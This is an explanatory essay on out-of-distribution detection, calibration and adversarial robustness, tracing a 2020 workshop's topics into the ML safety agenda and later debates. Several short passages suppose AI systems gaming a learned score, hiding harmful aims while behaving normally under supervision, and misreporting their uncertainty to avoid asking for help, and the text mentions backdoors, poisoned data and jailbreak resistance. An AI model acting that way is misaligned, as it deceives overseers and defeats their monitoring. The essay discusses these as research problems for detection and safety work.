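Suppose a detector gives higher scores to inputs that seem less familiar. Two familiar inputs score 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 flags both unfamiliar inputs but also one familiar input. Raising it to 0.7 avoids the false alarm but misses one unfamiliar input.

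AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Here the unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Postels and colleagues also used AUROC, with wrong and right answers in place of unfamiliar and familiar inputs.

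A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs will raise about 50 false alarms for each correct one.

### Why a house number can seem more likely than a dog

An obvious candidate for the score is the likelihood assigned by a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs. An image with a low likelihood should be unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and expressed likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits on average, but photographs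 of house numbers needed only 2.39, and images of a single plain colour needed 0.59. Three different types of generative model assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and averaging five models did not help.

This happens because of how probability spreads out in many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a model treats each as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, probability density is highest where every number equals its mean. Almost no training image lies there, because 3,072 random draws are almost never all average. Images with the same mean but 20% less variance would have a log-likelihood about 307 higher than the training images.

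House numbers are in much this position. Their average colour values are close to those of CIFAR-10, and their variance is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel. With equal means, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the gap in average log-likelihood between unfamiliar data $u$ and training data $t$ as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_u - \Sigma_t)\bigr\}$$

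The first factor is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the shared mean $x_0$, and $\Sigma_u$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariances of the two datasets. If the curvature is negative and the unfamiliar data vary less, the gap is positive. The approximation is crude, and the sign is certain only for a restricted version of one model. But the approximation correctly implies that making images greyer raises their likelihood by reducing their variance.

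Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, proposed a correction for one type of generative model, the variational autoencoder. It has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code. For each test image, the method first estimates the likelihood with the encoder's usual code. It then keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts the code to suit this one image, and estimates the likelihood again:

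$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{adjusted code}) - \log p(x \mid \text{encoder's code})$$

For a familiar image, the encoder's code is already nearly the best available, so adjusting it improves the likelihood estimate only slightly. Adjustment helps more with unfamiliar images because the encoder wasn't trained on them. An image that gets a high likelihood just because it is plain gets it under both the original and adjusted codes, so much of that advantage cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

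For a model trained on CIFAR-10, Likelihood Regret raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.19 to 0.88. The method works only if the adjustment is limited. When the researchers also adjusted the decoder, the model could fit any image, and the AUROC fell to 0.20. The score reached only 0.71 on photographs of faces and 0.69 on a collection of scenes, which resemble CIFAR-10 in texture, although the researchers described it as effective on all their tasks. Compression-based scores did better on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.91, but almost always rated random noise as more familiar than real photographs.

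### Unfamiliar medical images

House numbers are easy for a person to tell from dogs, and a hospital faces harder cases. In another contributed talk's paper, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, separated three kinds of unfamiliar image:

- images unrelated to the task, such as a hand X-ray given to a chest model;
- images taken or prepared incorrectly, such as a side view given to a model trained on frontal views;
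- correctly taken images of a disease that was absent from the training data.

They ran detectors on frontal and side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs and slides of lymph node tissue. To test for unseen diseases, they trained the chest models on ten conditions and held back four: enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. They also tuned the detectors on some unfamiliar sources and tested them on others, because a developer can't anticipate everything that users will submit.

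Many detectors recognised unrelated and badly prepared images well, except on the tissue slides. But on both kinds of chest X-ray, no detector recognised unseen diseases significantly better than chance. This isn't surprising, since a frontal X-ray of a collapsed lung looks mostly like an ordinary chest X-ray, and the distinguishing sign may take up only a small part of the image. We therefore can't assume that a detector that reliably rejects hand X-rays will recognise a new disease, where a confident wrong diagnosis could do the most harm. The best method on average was also one of the simplest, a classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar examples using the diagnostic network's internal features.

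Results from 2025 still vary widely between datasets. The method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reached an AUROC of 0.91 on tissue images but only 0.73 on one set of skin images, where its false positive rate was 74% at a true positive rate of 95%. A benchmark in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) also includes images with familiar diagnoses from other devices and patient populations, so a detector that rejected them all would be too strict.

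### Rejecting attacks by their low confidence

Low confidence can also serve as a defence against deliberate attack. Standard adversarial training shows the model attacked images and trains it to give the right label with high confidence. This works for attacks of the type and size used in training, but often fails just beyond them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained the model to become less confident as the attack gets larger. For a change $\delta$ to the image, with a maximum size $\epsilon$ in training, the target probabilities are

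$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,y_{\text{correct}} + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

Here $y_{\text{correct}}$ gives all the probability to the right class, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. With ten classes, the target for the right class is 41% when the change is one-tenth of the maximum size. At half the maximum, the target is close to 10% for every class. In use, the system rejects any image that the model classifies with confidence below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the system rejected at most 1% of the ordinary images that the model classified correctly.

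They then searched for attacks that produce high confidence in a wrong answer, and counted the errors among images that passed the threshold. On house numbers, standard adversarial training had an error rate of 56.0% under the attack type used in training and 99.4% under a new type that limits the overall size of the change. The new method reduced these rates to 39.1% and 29.0%. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than standard adversarial training under the familiar attack type (68.4% versus 62.7%) but much better under the new one (52.2% versus 98.4%). It also made fewer errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images before any were rejected (10.1% versus 16.6%).

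The results depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched for attacks, as with the defences later retested with AutoAttack. On images of house numbers, the strongest single attack produced an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% when the researchers took the worst of all their attacks for each image. Even at its best, the method failed to detect many successful attacks.

### The wrong question

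In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), including Andrew Wilson, one of the organisers of the 2018 workshop, challenged most of these approaches to detection. They argued that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor its internal features measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A digit classifier may be uncertain about a badly written 7, though 7s are familiar, and may label a cat confidently. Distance between internal features is also unreliable, because a classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these need not separate those classes from everything else. If a cat and a 7 have the same features, no threshold on those features can tell them apart, so Li and colleagues called such errors irreducible. They found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove the mismatch, and that generative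 models have limits of their own.

The failure on unseen chest diseases fits this argument well. Confusing uncertain inputs with unfamiliar ones is a serious fault in a detector meant to find new diseases or new kinds of input. It matters less if the detector is meant to decide when a model should abstain, because flagging an ambiguous 7 is useful even though the 7 is familiar. The cat image that the model classifies confidently is a problem for both purposes.

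Abstention is also the more practical aim for language models, since it is often unclear which inputs are unfamiliar to them. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can still work in a narrow application. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to match requests to 150 services, and tested whether it could recognise requests that none of the services covered. SNGP raised the AUROC on this test from 0.90 to 0.97.

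A chatbot that writes free text is harder to assess. It can phrase one answer in many ways, so the probability of a particular sentence is not the probability that its content is true. Developers need a separate estimate of correctness, which they can then test for calibration like any other confidence. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and abstaining scores zero. At confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile on average if

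$$c - k(1-c) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the model should answer only above 75% confidence. If errors carry no penalty, as on a test that counts only right answers, guessing is always better than abstaining. The rule also depends on calibration. The model from the start of this section, which is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, would give all of those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each. A high AUROC would not prevent this loss, because AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, while the threshold applies to the confidence itself.

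## The workshop's subjects in the ML safety agenda

The organisers of UDL 2020 mentioned self-driving vehicles and medical imaging in their call for papers, but not catastrophic risks from AI. Of the 140 titles that ICML lists for the poster session, only one, about cats and Covid-19, contains the word "safety". None contains "alignment", which usually means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants.

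A year later most of the workshop's subjects had a place in a research agenda for AI safety. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They divided it under four heads:

- robustness, or withstanding attacks and unusual events;
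- monitoring, or detecting misuse, judging when to trust a model, and finding abilities or flaws that its developers don't know about;
- alignment, or building models that represent human values and pursue them safely;
- systemic safety, or using machine learning to reduce dangers in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

The table shows where the workshop's main subjects went, and what the agenda proposed beyond most of the work done in 2020.

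| Workshop subject | Head in the agenda | Further work proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Robustness | Tests with extreme events that are hard even for people, and with models whose outputs change their surroundings |
| Adversarial examples | Robustness | Attacks that a person can see, or that the defender doesn't know in advance |
| OOD detection | Monitoring | Detectors that flag new kinds of misuse, help explain the anomaly and raise few false alarms |
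| Calibration | Monitoring | Calibrated confidence for whole sentences and paragraphs, and on data unlike the training data |

One of the agenda's examples of an extreme event was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual prices and set off a feedback loop that erased a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. A set of test photographs can't reproduce this kind of failure, because a classifier's answer to one photograph doesn't change the next one.

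The workshop barely covered two of the agenda's areas, alignment and systemic safety. The agenda also extended monitoring to honesty, abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, and backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. Two workshop papers had studied poisoned training data, which is one way to plant a backdoor.

### Shared authors

Three of the agenda's four authors had papers at the workshop. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the paper that introduced DeepAugment, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the test of 204 classifiers. The fourth, John Schulman of OpenAI, had none. The four also thanked Thomas Dietterich, one of the workshop's organisers, for feedback on the agenda.

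The agenda cites the DeepAugment paper and the one on confidence-calibrated adversarial training, but not the test of 204 classifiers. It also cites what appear to be later versions, by the same teams and under new titles, of three workshop papers on ensembles, test-time adaptation and guarantees for OOD detection. That makes at least five of the agenda's 210 references.

None of this shows that the workshop led to the agenda. Hendrycks had co-written papers on OOD detection in 2017 and on corrupted images in 2019. Steinhardt and Schulman had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and the agenda extended that paper's treatment of robustness. The simplest explanation is that the same people brought existing interests to both the workshop and the agenda.

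### The case for relevance to existential safety

The agenda was written for academics, and its lead author, Hendrycks, thought many of them would not welcome a full discussion of existential risk. He and a co-author made the argument from existential risk in a 2022 post for readers who already took the risk seriously. They rated each research area from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability.

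Robustness to attack scored three for importance. Developers might train one network to score how good a plan is for people, and a second AI system to find plans with high scores. If the first network makes mistakes, the second is rewarded for finding and exploiting them, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. If one plan in a million is harmful but gets the top score, a developer who checks a thousand random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while a system that searches for the highest score may find it quickly. Systems that watch for destructive behaviour also need to be robust to attack.

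This argument is strongest for AI systems that optimise against a learned score, and it supports work on a much broader kind of robustness than most researchers had studied. The post acknowledged that the field concentrated on particular small changes to images and neglected large or unforeseen attacks.

Anomaly detection also scored three for importance, because it might reveal many hazards, such as a model gaming its score, a user trying a new form of misuse, or an AI system already causing harm on a small scale. A detector could alert a person or switch the system to a cautious fallback. But Hendrycks and the co-author also listed the objection that a warning is useless if the system has already become unstoppable. In the workshop's chest X-ray results, detectors missed new diseases in images that otherwise looked ordinary. Detectors might also miss an AI system that hid harmful aims,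 since it would presumably behave normally most of the time.

Calibration scored two for importance. The post compared a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are unreliable, operators learn to ignore them and may miss a real warning. Even accurate dials only help if someone is able and willing to act on them. Calibrated uncertainty might also help with disputed moral questions, since a system that is unsure which values are right has less reason to pursue one of them to an extreme.

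The post gave all four of its alignment topics the maximum score for neglect. Anomaly detection scored two, and calibration and robustness to attack scored one each. So even on this favourable view, the workshop's subjects already had many more researchers than other important problems did.

### An objection from deployment

Four months after the workshop, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had taken a much less favourable view of robustness research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He rated ten research areas by how much they help existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral significance to human extinction. OOD robustness, meaning good behaviour under distribution shift, scored 1 out of 10. Only preference learning, which trains systems to infer what people want, scored as low. Interpretability,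 the study of how models work internally, scored 8. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective".

The argument against robustness research has three main steps:

1. Companies release an AI system once it is reliable enough.
2. Progress on robustness therefore brings the release forward, and leaves reliability at the time of release about the same.
3. Earlier release does little for humanity's long-term survival, and researchers in this area rarely think about how the technology will affect society.

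Critch expected companies to fund robustness work anyway, because they need robust systems to sell products. He therefore predicted that its neglect would fall from 3 out of 10 in 2020 to 1 by 2030.

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged the first step. Suppose a company scores a system's reliability and speed out of ten. If it releases the system once reliability reaches 7, research only changes how soon that happens. But if it releases the system once the two scores add up to 12, a system with a reliability of 5 needs a speed of 7. If research raises reliability to 7, the company can release the system at a speed of 5, and customers get a slower but more reliable product.

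Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data. The leading models of 2026 are widely used even though they still fail some easy questions, which suggests that companies do trade reliability against usefulness. But it could also mean that the reliability threshold is low for chatbots and much higher for cars.

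The claim about incentives is also stronger for common faults than for rare ones. A company has a strong reason to fix a fault that annoys customers daily. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that it has much less reason to prepare for an event outside anyone's experience, even if that event would do the most damage. If they are right, the market will produce a good deal of robustness, but perhaps not the kind that prevents a catastrophe.

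The complaint that researchers ignore society applies less to the agenda. Critch made an exception for a 2018 paper by Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, which had only eight citations at the time. The agenda cites the same paper in its case for anomaly detection, which it describes as a tool for organisations such as those running nuclear plants and air traffic control.

A deeper disagreement is about which risks are largest. Critch later wrote that the largest share of existential risk came from problems such as competition and political instability in a world full of AI systems that each serve their own users, rather than from individual systems having the wrong objectives. Christiano thought many people would expect much of the harm to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it in training. On that view, distribution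 shift is central because developers can test a system only before release but need it to behave well afterwards.

One can also accept the point about commercial incentives and still reject the ranking. Governments have strong reasons to adapt to AI too, so the case for putting governance first depends on governments responding less well than companies.

### Which problems shrink as models improve

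Part of this dispute can be tested. If models become more robust and better calibrated simply by becoming more capable, ordinary commercial progress will solve these problems and safety researchers can add little. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, measured how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability.

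They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning in a matrix $B$, with one row per model and one column per test. After rescaling each test to have the same mean and variance, they found the direction $v$ along which the models differed most. The capability score of model $i$ is then

$$\text{capability}_i = (Bv)_i$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. The researchers then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking by safety score. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one, and −100% means the reverse. For image models they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy, and for calibration they used accuracy on the same test.

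| Safety measure | Models | Correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them (ImageNet-A) | Image | 97.9 |
| Resistance to small, deliberate changes | Image | −41.8 |
| Accuracy on text altered to mislead older models (AdvGLUE) | Language | 65.5 |
| Resistance to prompts that bypass refusals | Language | −28.4 to −42.8 |
| Brier score | Language | 95.5 |
| Root mean square calibration error | Language | 20.1 |

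The last measure is like expected calibration error, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. It gave a similar result for image models, with a correlation of 15.2%.

The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. If $a(c)$ is the share of answers that are right at confidence $c$, the score for whether an answer is right splits into

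$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c)-c)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)(1-a(c))\bigr]$$

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.21, while a perfectly calibrated model at 90% scores 0.09. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended against using the Brier score to compare the calibration of different models. The score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on one model.

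The ImageNet-A result supports Critch, since better image models improved on these difficult photographs anyway. The calibration result supports Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing* and proposed the idea for it. The results on attacks also support him but are harder to interpret. Most of the 63 image models in that test were versions of four network designs, trained against attacks of different sizes. The negative correlation may therefore largely reflect the tradeoff between robustness and ordinary accuracy, and it doesn't show that a more capable model is easier to attack.

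Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advised researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren’t solved with scale". The study left out anomaly detection because it lacked established benchmarks, so it does not show whether scale solves that problem. A correlation also cannot show how much a problem matters for human survival.

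Later work on language models found a similar split between calibration and the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut described a test of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, which used the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. Chat models were poorly calibrated, and more capable ones were no better calibrated. But confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models. For example, a model might give 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. These probabilities are poorly calibrated, but a developer who knows the pattern can avoid every error by having the model abstain below 0.85.

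### Agents that ask for help

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, gives distribution shift a much larger role in AI safety than the workshop's organisers did. Plaut reasons that developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, a likely cause is some difference between the two settings. The argument covers both a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian away from a crossing and a system that behaves well only while people supervise it. Plaut excludes faults already present in training, most privacy problems, and harm from interactions between individually safe systems.

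More training data can't remove every such failure. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter might later find a vase in the way. Nothing in its training would indicate whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. Plaut therefore wants AI systems to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action.

Noticing that a situation differs from training has proved difficult. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. Plaut and collaborators let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several rules for when it should do so. Ensembles and another established out-of-distribution detection method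 did no better than asking for help at random. A moved coin is probably too subtle a change for methods developed mainly on image datasets.

Two simple rules did better: asking for help when the agent's highest action probability was low, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second worked best, probably because an agent that had missed the coin kept playing and so had more chances to ask. This rule would be of little use if the wrong goal were harmful, since the agent might do damage before asking.

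Cautious behavior may be easier to achieve. Plaut and collaborators gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that required software tools. Adding an instruction to quit in specified risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. They had not yet compared this with an instruction that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.

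There is also a theoretical reason to ask for help. Suppose an agent must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to a reward at every later step and the other to none, with no way back. Trial and error can't solve this, because the first mistake is permanent. A mentor can. Let $R_T$ be the reward the agent loses over $T$ steps compared with the mentor, and $Q_T$ the number of times it asks for help. Plaut and colleagues proved that an algorithm exists for which

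$$\frac{R_T}{T} \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Q_T}{T} \to 0$$

In the long run the agent does almost as well as the mentor and rarely needs to ask. But the proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which is what failed in CoinRun.

Plaut also accepts that a system with harmful aims would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. The method is therefore meant to shape a system's behaviour during training, not to detect harmful aims it already has. Detecting those would require a detector that doesn't rely on the system's own reports.
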